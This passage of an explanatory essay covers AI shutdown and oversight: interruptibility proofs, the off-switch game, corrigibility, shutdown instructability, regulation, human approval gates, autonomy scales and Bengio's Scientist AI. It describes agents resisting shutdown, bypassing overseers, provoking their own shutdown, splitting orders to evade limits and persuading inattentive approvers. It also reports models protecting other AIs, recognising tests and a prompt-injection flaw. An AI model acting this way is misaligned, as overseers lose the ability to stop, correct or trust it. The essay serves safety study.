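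Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with a second example, in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent can stay put and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, or take a route that earns 1 at every step, which is worth 2. But at one point on that route, people interrupt the agent at least half the time, and it earns nothing for that step when they do, so the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay put, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning learns to take the route. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, it should update its estimate with an action drawn from its own ordinary policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it.

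These results have limits. The agent has to explore enough to learn, so the proof requires the button to fail some of the time at first. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the button works with probability 1 − 1/log t at step t, so it would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Other schedules fail less often, but Orseau and Armstrong leave open how quickly the failure rate can fall. The proof for Q-learning and Sarsa also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents.

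The proof does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. This is its most important limit for current AI, because developers commonly use such methods to train language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes them with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without a change, and Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether an easy change exists for all of them.

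"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that safe interruptibility is possible for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, although nobody could build this agent because it would need unlimited computing power.

A safely interruptible agent acts as if it will not be interrupted again, so it does not prepare for interruptions. But a hospital that switches off its purchasing agent at 2 a.m. every night will want it to finish or cancel any half-placed orders first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

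### The off-switch game

Designers can get an agent to accept interruptions by leaving them out of its calculations or by giving it a reason to want them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

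Suppose the hospital's buyer is considering an order that would be worth +10 to the hospital with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. Placing the order at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the buyer waits for a pharmacist who always judges correctly, the good order goes ahead and the bad one does not, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

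The buyer gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the pharmacist's decision whether the order is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect overseer's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

Real pharmacists make mistakes. If the pharmacist wrongly blocks a good order or allows a bad one with probability e, waiting is worth

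0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, the buyer's own chance of being wrong. The same holds for any order with these stakes that the buyer thinks is probably good. If the buyer is 99% sure the order is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for a perfect pharmacist is worth 9.9. Waiting for a pharmacist who errs 2% of the time is worth only 9.7, so the buyer would rather bypass that pharmacist.

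Bypassing the off switch is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the agent's calculation depends on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A buyer that is badly mistaken about what the hospital needs may also be 99% sure, and it would then bypass the pharmacist in the cases where the hospital needs the switch.

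The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and let the person allow an action of value U with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the pharmacist would be wrong about 27% of the time on orders worth +10 or −10, and about 48% of the time on orders worth +1 or −1. The buyer would therefore still do better to wait in the example. With the same odds on an order worth +1 or −1, it would do better to act at once, because 48% is above the 40% limit.

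If the pharmacist pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than acting, because the press would carry no information about the order. The game therefore differs from the warehouse example, where the robot was shut down because of rain, not because fetching boxes was a mistake.

An agent with too little confidence in its own estimates is less useful, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance uncertainty against usefulness. Some uncertainty is still necessary, however. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the robot estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates.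 If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A buyer that has read ten years of the hospital's orders might be in this position. As it learned more, it would become less uncertain and have less reason to wait.

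### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a broader standard. A corrigible AI system goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though agents usually have reasons to resist. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a faulty shutdown button, or at least report them. It must also stay correctable when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

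Rewarding such an agent for shutting down when someone presses the button can give it a reason to influence whether anyone presses it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the buying agent expects a reward of 10 from continuing its work. A reward of 5 for shutting down gives it a reason to keep people from pressing the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by placing an alarming order.

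A method called utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two cases equal. If the buyer gets 5 extra points for shutting down in the first case, it expects 10 either way and gains nothing by influencing the decision. But it also gains nothing from a working button, so it would not spend even a small amount to repair a broken one. It might also start other programs that keep ordering after it has stopped.

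Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, review this method and a later one, causal indifference. A causally indifferent agent plans both for receiving a shutdown command and for not receiving one, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to keep the button working and to avoid creating programs it cannot stop, but no reason to tell people what they need to know to make a good decision. MIRI called the problem of building a corrigible agent "wide-open" when it announced the paper by Soares and colleagues. Carey and Everitt found no later algorithm that solved it across a range of simple examples.

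### What counts as a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer a conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user closes the first. They define shutdown instructability, a property with three conditions, which rules out both behaviours.

Obedience means that the system always shuts down on request:

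P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created have stopped. The "do" means that the condition covers any request, including one that nobody would normally make.

Vigilance requires the person to request a shutdown whenever stopping the system would be better than letting it continue, given what the person knows. The system must keep the person vigilant, so it cannot hide its mistakes.

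Caution means that stopping the system leaves people no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, the buyer might become the only holder of the hospital's supplier records, so a sensible pharmacist would hesitate to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions does people no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks for a shutdown and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable.

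They contrast this with "shutdown alignment", in which a system shuts down whenever people would be better off, whether or not anyone asks. A buyer could do this by inferring the pharmacists' wishes from their past orders while ignoring their commands. Such a buyer needs less supervision, but if the pharmacists changed their minds, it might keep following their old preferences, whereas an obedient buyer would stop when told to. The best argument for obedience over good judgement alone is that it protects people even when the system has misunderstood them.

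The vigilance condition is hard to meet. For example, a pharmacist with three hundred orders to check in a morning will miss some. The definition also permits some manipulation. A system that cured cancer could manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were still better off overall. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that would meet their conditions. However, checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for people, and designers who could specify that exactly would have much less need for an off switch.

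"Shutdown" can be hard to define. Carey and Everitt note that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may accomplish little. Ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and return control to people in an orderly way.

### Definitions in engineering and law

Engineers and lawmakers say more about the controls around an agent than about its incentives. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. Interruptibility is the eighth of that report's ten principles. It requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

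To achieve this, developers are supposed to put the controls outside the agent's reasoning, in software it cannot change. Perez reports that some frontier models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's cooperation. The controls should also allow milder responses than a full stop. A hospital might first slow the buyer's orders, then block orders for one drug, and cancel all the buyer's passwords only if the problem continues.

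Including reversal makes this definition much more useful for the pharmacist at noon, but also harder to meet. Some developers propose grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. This could work well for database changes, but it would not work for a drug that a patient has already taken, so "at any point" has to mean before the effects become permanent.

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower rule. Article 14 requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to let human overseers interrupt those systems with a "stop" button or something similar that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to override or reverse the systems' outputs. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that the systems should have built-in constraints that they cannot override.

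Perez criticises Article 14 for requiring the button without specifying who may order a stop, what evidence they need, what counts as a safe state or who is responsible if the stop comes too late. No public authority has the power to press the button. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it in some circumstances, but leaves many of the same questions open.

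Perez argues that a law on stopping AI should answer four questions: what people can technically stop, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers vary with the technology. Anyone can see that a person is trapped in an escalator, and anyone may press the stop button. In a chemical plant, a sudden stop can cause an explosion, so trained staff have to shut down the equipment in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. An AI agent may combine these difficulties and also act to prevent the stop.

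The hospital's buyer has some of each. An absurd order is as easy for a pharmacist to see as a trapped passenger. Stopping the buyer halfway through replacing one supplier with another might leave the hospital with neither, so the shutdown steps need a set sequence. If the supplier's own automated system has already reserved stock, the two organisations also have to coordinate.

Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The three are the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law.

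The table compares how the main definitions treat the four properties.

| Definition | Stop mechanism | No resistance | No learned avoidance | Reversible effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong) | Assumed, with some failures at first | Follows if learning succeeds | Main requirement | Not covered |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Assumed | Holds if the agent is uncertain enough and the overseer good enough | Not covered, because the game has one decision | Not covered |
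| Corrigibility (Soares and colleagues) | The agent repairs it or reports a fault | Required | Required, including after the agent modifies itself | Not covered |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Must also stop any agents the system created | Required | Not covered separately | Not covered, but stopping must not leave people badly off |
| Singapore Consensus | Required | The agent must be unable to tamper | Not covered | Required |
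| Article 14 of the AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Only in a recital | Not covered | Overseers can reverse outputs |

The theoretical definitions mostly concern the agent's incentives, while the practical ones concern controls that work regardless of them. A developer would want both, because controls can have gaps that a capable agent might find, and an agent with good incentives can still make a serious mistake that someone has to undo.

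### Are non-agentic systems interruptible by default?

Shutdown cannot keep a system without goals from reaching a goal, so such a system may seem to need none of this. If its training worked, the hospital's forecaster has no more reason to stay switched on than a pocket calculator does. This is an advantage over the buyer, whose good behaviour may depend on how uncertain it is or on a correction to its rewards.

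A stateless forecaster, which starts each question with no memory of earlier ones, also cannot learn from an interruption while it is in use. This can change if a developer adds a store of notes. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) says that memory turns a stateless language model into a stateful agent.

Learned avoidance can return through how people choose between versions of a model. Suppose the hospital group suspends its forecaster for a week after every false alarm, and at the end of the year keeps whichever version ran for the most days. After several rounds, it will tend to have a version that rarely predicts shortages. No version had the goal of avoiding suspension, but the group kept the ones that avoided it, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because of rain. The group could prevent this by scoring every version on the accuracy of its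 forecasts for the same days, including days when it was suspended. More generally, the problem would not arise under consequence invariance, where training never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its answers.

A system's lack of goals does not provide a way to stop it. An escalator has no goals, yet riders failed to stop the one near Boston. Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that a similar problem is common with AI. Two language models classified 1,213 reported cases of harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. People were more likely to stop systems with more autonomy. Where AI produced information, as in deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people often had some practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, so the 80% figure may not hold for AI in general, but they are good evidence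 against assuming that people will stop a system just because it does not resist.

A developer who publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to stop it. Anyone with a copy can then run the model, and switching off the developer's computers does not stop the other copies.

Reversing an answer can be harder than reversing an action. If the buyer orders 500 vials by mistake, the pharmacist may be able to cancel the order before it ships. If the forecaster sends 50 hospitals a mistaken estimate that a drug has a 60% chance of running out, it can send a correction, but some of them may already have bought extra stock. Other answers are impossible to reverse. Someone who has read how to make a nerve agent still knows how after the system that explained it is switched off.

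People may also come to depend on a system that is not pursuing that as a goal. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The stop was disruptive without any resistance from the models, and withdrawing a widely used predictor would cause the same kind of trouble.

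If the hospital's pharmacists have stopped tracking shortages themselves, switching off the forecaster might leave patients without their drugs. The forecaster would then fail what Carey and Everitt call the condition of caution, and managers might keep it running even when it is faulty. The hospital can avoid this by having a pharmacist prepare a forecast without the system every month and by practising for a week with it switched off.

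## From machine output to action: human approval and degrees of autonomy

If a pharmacist stops the hospital group's automated buyer at noon, the morning's orders have already gone out. A human gate works earlier, by holding each output until a person approves it. The hospital group can put gates at several points between the model and its suppliers, and their position largely determines how autonomous the system is.

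### The path of one order

Suppose the model writes a request for 400 vials of an antibiotic. So far this is only text. The scaffold finds the request, checks its format and fills in the supplier's order form. Once the scaffold submits the form, the supplier's computer reserves the stock, and a few hours later the vials leave the warehouse. A pharmacist can refuse the order until the scaffold submits the form, but after that can only try to cancel it.

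The strictest arrangement requires human approval before each action. The scaffold holds every order form until a pharmacist clicks "approve". Alternatively, the scaffold could show the day's orders in a single list. This is quicker to approve and can reveal patterns that are hidden when orders are reviewed one at a time, such as eleven separate requests for the same antibiotic. But one click then releases every order, including any mistake the pharmacist missed in a long list.

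A gate on exceptions lets routine orders through and holds only those that meet some condition, such as a price above $5,000 or a supplier the hospital has never used. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Osmani, describes programming tools in which several agents work continuously through a queue of tasks and a person steps in only when something fails. The condition can also be the model's own confidence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks of AI agents, describes agents that schedule a human check when their confidence drops. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and reward training made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

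The hospital can also do without a gate, so that the scaffold submits every order as soon as the model writes it.

An approval gate controls only the actions that pass through it. Before ordering, the buyer may ask three suppliers for quotes, which already reveals that the hospital is running short. Qi and colleagues describe a more serious case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw that Microsoft has since repaired meant a specially written email could expose a user's sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. They point out that such a malicious instruction can make a chat model write misleading text, but can make a model with tools run code or send files to an attacker. A hospital that checks purchases but not outgoing messages would miss this kind of attack. No one approved the break-in at Hugging Face that, as Perez recounts, OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

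### The same model with different gates

The hospital can move or remove a gate by changing a few lines of the scaffold. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary agent that a user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. They keep the model, tools and request the same and change only the user's role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request. At the highest, the agent finds the literature, analyses the data and writes the whole report, while the user can only watch or switch it off.

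Autonomy also differs from having many affordances. Feng and colleagues compare two agents. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous, although it can do much less.

Training still has some influence on autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a deployment's autonomy as depending on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how users supervise it. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, its programming agent, Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model that never asked would run with more autonomy in the same scaffold. Anthropic adds that Claude may not pause at the right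 moments.

An approval gate limits what a model can do about any goals it got from training, but doesn't change those goals. A model without goals can also be part of a very autonomous system. For example, a nightly script could place an order without human review whenever a forecasting model estimates the chance of a shortage at more than 30%.

### Scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. In the version that researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upwards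 it acts without waiting for approval or objection. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10 it ignores the person.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a great deal when nobody is paying attention. If the pharmacist is off sick, a level 5 system places no orders and the hospital may run short, while a level 6 system places every order, including the mistaken ones.

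*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, places this scale at the start of a long history that includes the levels of driving automation. Later researchers proposed grading four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single number would not show that the hospital's drafter is almost fully automatic in the first three stages and waits for a person only at the last.

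Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning, can edit the agent's work and can take over a task. A consultant gives advice and preferences but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to take a consequential action, and an observer has only an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five roles. The word "approver" is a little misleading, since someone who has to approve every action is closer to an operator.

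Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate its certificate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it alone on a set of tasks, then gradually add human help until it reached a chosen success rate. This test seems to confuse autonomy with ability, which Feng and colleagues otherwise treat as separate. An incompetent buyer that never consulted anyone would fail the tasks when run alone and miss the top rating, even though it would run unsupervised in the hospital.

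*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. In a "simple processor", the code only displays or stores the model's output. A "router" uses the output to choose between paths written by a programmer. In a "tool call", the model chooses a function and the values to give it. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop. A "fully autonomous agent", the highest level, writes new code and runs it.

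Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, draws a simpler distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, prewritten code determines the order of the steps, and models do the work within them. In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

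The table applies the four schemes to versions of the hospital's system.

| System | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster that shows a number to a pharmacist | Level 1, because it suggests no orders | Operator | Simple processor | A single model call |
| Drafter whose every order needs approval | Level 5 | Closest to operator | Tool call | Workflow, if code determines the steps |
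| Buyer that asks only about orders above $5,000 | Level 5 for large orders, 7 or higher for the rest | Approver | Multi-step agent | Agent |
| Buyer that asks nobody | Level 7 or higher | Observer | Multi-step agent, or fully autonomous if it writes and runs code | Agent |
| Nightly script that orders when a forecast exceeds 30% | Level 7 or higher | Observer | Router | Workflow |

The nightly script is near the top of the two scales based on human involvement because it acts without any approval, but near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the model inside it controls very little. A programming agent that writes its own code but has to ask before running each command ranks the opposite way. A hospital that wants to know whether a person will see an order in time should use one of the first two scales. Mitchell and colleagues' scale is better for judging how predictable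 the system's actions are.

Whether any existing agent counts as fully autonomous depends on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. But by the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table, a programming agent is fully autonomous if it writes code and runs it without asking, as many now do.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build agents that can write and run code beyond limits people set beforehand. They reviewed agent products and research in terms of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that people face greater risks as they give up control. An early mistake can spread through later steps, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so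 they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a block in a way they didn't foresee.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the mistake. The example strongly supports keeping a person between a computer's warning and an irreversible decision. The check worked because people could consult other warning systems instead of only rechecking the faulty one.

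The argument is less convincing as a case against all code-writing agents. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but they accept that assistance and efficiency can improve as autonomy increases. An agent that writes and runs code on an isolated test computer may do no damage outside it if the isolation works. Feng and colleagues think careful development of unsupervised agents may be justified in such settings. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and would want artificial general intelligence to be semi-autonomous too, if anyone builds it.

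### How much autonomy people allow

The best public data on everyday use come from Anthropic, which analysed millions of interactions with its models from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

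Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can also run tests to check an agent's work, whereas checking is harder in medicine or law.

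The median turn, or stretch of unattended work, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and the product's design mattered as well as the models' ability. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

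Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and nearly half of the actions were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, are harder to check, but only 67% of actions on them had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

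These percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the actions, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Anthropic also could not tell whether a customer reviewed the results later, or whether an action was real or part of a test.

AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, AI completed 91.3% of code changes as of September 2026, but about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains that this could mean setting the direction, correcting the AI several times or rewriting central parts by hand.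 The other 11.9% counted as fully autonomous because they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so even some of those had human guidance. But a person can steer a change without checking the final version, so these figures don't show how many changes passed through a human approval gate.

Some agents may already handle money with little supervision. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own. A year later, Anthropic found agents in its sample that traded cryptocurrency for profit largely without human direction, although it could not tell whether the trades were real.

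### When approval is only nominal

Approval is nominal when the person's decision doesn't depend on whether the action is a good one. The pharmacist still clicks the button, but would approve a harmful order as readily as a sensible one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. The 93% figure fits this account but doesn't prove it. If 7% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 93%. Someone who refused 7% of requests at random would have the same acceptance rate but catch only 7% of the bad ones. To tell these reviewers apart, Anthropic would need to know which requests deserved refusal.

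A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Automation*, a short essay by Sheridan, who co-authored the ten-level scale, lists misplaced trust and the abandonment of responsibility among the signs that people have become alienated from an automated task. Sheridan divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A pharmacist who only approves finished drafts does little of the planning or diagnosis, and may gradually lose the knowledge that makes approval useful.

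A gate on exceptions makes this worse in one respect. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. The usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. In the hospital, the pharmacist would see only the strangest orders and have no recent practice with ordinary ones.

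Experimental results are mixed on which part of a task to leave to people. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots under manual control and two levels of automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to fire. With full automation, the pilot gave up that decision too. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full, which suggests that making a real decision kept them alert.

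*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested people on a simulated control task that changed as they worked. When people and the computer generated the options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. When the computer chose between the options, people had less work and were more aware of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. This partly conflicts with the pilot experiment, since here people stayed more aware after giving up the choice. Both experiments involved continuous control, which does not closely resemble approving purchase orders. People who kept the final decision did improve the results in Baek and colleagues' ordering game, which is closer to the hospital's case.

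Even a conscientious reviewer needs time and independent information. A pharmacist who reviews 300 draft orders in three hours has 36 seconds for each. If the screen shows only the model's summary, the pharmacist can catch an order that contradicts itself but not one based on a wrong stock count. The pharmacist must also be free to refuse. If managers complain about every delayed order but never about an unnecessary one, pharmacists will learn to approve.

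The hospital could measure this by planting mistakes. If it adds 20 bad orders to a week's drafts and pharmacists stop four, the gate catches roughly 20% of such mistakes, however strict the written procedure is. The hospital should repeat the test at busy times and with different kinds of mistake, since testing only obvious errors would make the gate look better than it is.

Companies can also have another model approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model blocks actions that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

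Weak human approval is more dangerous when the system has goals. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Training the hospital's drafter on how often pharmacists accept its orders would push it somewhat in this direction. Such training would favour orders that look reasonable at a glance, and would reward a persuasive explanation even if the order was unnecessary.

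### The case for fewer gates

Human approval slows work. If a pharmacist needs two minutes for each draft, 300 drafts take ten hours, and an urgent order may wait behind routine ones. The Decoder reports that Google completed one complicated code migration six times faster than a year earlier by having agents and developers work together. AI can therefore save a great deal of time while people remain involved, though the example doesn't show how much more time Google would have saved without them. Companies also face pressure from competitors that drop human approval first.

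A simple calculation shows when checking an order is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the order is bad, c the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, L the loss that this prevents and k the cost of the review. The review pays for itself if

p × c × L > k

Suppose 1% of orders are bad, a pharmacist catches 70% of those, and each review costs $2 of the pharmacist's time. Reviewing is worthwhile only if a bad order would cost the hospital more than about $286. A $40 order for gloves would hardly be worth checking, but a mistaken order for a scarce cancer drug could cost far more than $286. This is a good argument for requiring approval only for exceptional orders, especially as a pharmacist with 15 orders to check will probably catch more mistakes than one with 300.

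Some work is also too complicated for a person to follow step by step. Feng and colleagues suggest that people may then introduce errors the agent would have avoided. If an agent rewrites a program hundreds of times in an hour, a programmer would find it hard to approve each line and would probably do more good by testing the finished version. Testing works less well for the hospital's buyer, because there is no test copy of the drug market in which to try an order.

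Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its data support the claim that experienced users supervise in ways other than approving each action. The argument is strongest for reversible actions. When an order can't be cancelled, watching the agent is a poor substitute for approving the order beforehand, because the person watching may notice a mistake only after the money is spent.

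The calculation for exceptions also assumes that bad orders are accidents. A buyer that favours full shelves might place two orders of $4,900 to stay under the $5,000 limit. The hospital could apply the limit to each drug's weekly total, but the buyer would still have a reason to look for another way around it.

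## The Scientist AI: a design for prediction without goals

A system with no preference about whether the shelves are full would have no reason to get around the hospital's limits. In June 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build AI without such preferences.

Bengio and colleagues first described the Scientist AI in 2025, without equations. It had a world model that generated theories to explain data and an inference machine that used those theories to estimate how likely an answer was to be true. They suggested using it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaced this outline with a more exact design and a mathematical argument for its safety. In the new version, a Predictor estimates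 probabilities, an Explainer suggests hypotheses for the Predictor to consider, and a scaffold of ordinary code decides which answers to release.

### How training creates unintended goals

Bengio blames both imitation and reinforcement learning for unintended goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post from September 2026, he distinguishes three kinds of reward. Reasoning training rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks, often with software tools. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters like, or that a model of those raters scores highly. Nobody writes down the goal in alignment training. The model learns to please the raters, who often prefer flattery to the truth.

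In an April 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He thought imitation explained this better than reward, because people often protect others like themselves, while it is hard to see what a model gains by protecting another AI. His September post offers another possible explanation, which is that reward-seeking agents have a reason to cooperate whenever their goals overlap. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether training by imitation or by reward is responsible, but the Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both sources of goals.

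AI companies try to correct unwanted goals with further training and monitoring. Bengio calls this a game of cat and mouse, partly because the most advanced models can recognise some tests and behave differently during them. He accepts that nobody has shown these methods will fail.

### "X is true" and "someone said X"

The first step in making a Scientist AI is to rewrite the training data, a process LawZero calls contextualization. Software adds the source and date to each claim, so "the drug works" might become "the manufacturer stated in a 2025 press release that the drug works". The new sentence is true if the manufacturer made that statement, even if the drug doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements keep the plain form, or "factual syntax". Even a theory in a scientific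 paper is normally treated as a claim by its authors.

The same method works for sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello, and "Torture is wrong" becomes a record that somebody said torture is wrong. Philosophers can accept the second record whatever they think about the nature of morality. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system would discover moral truths.

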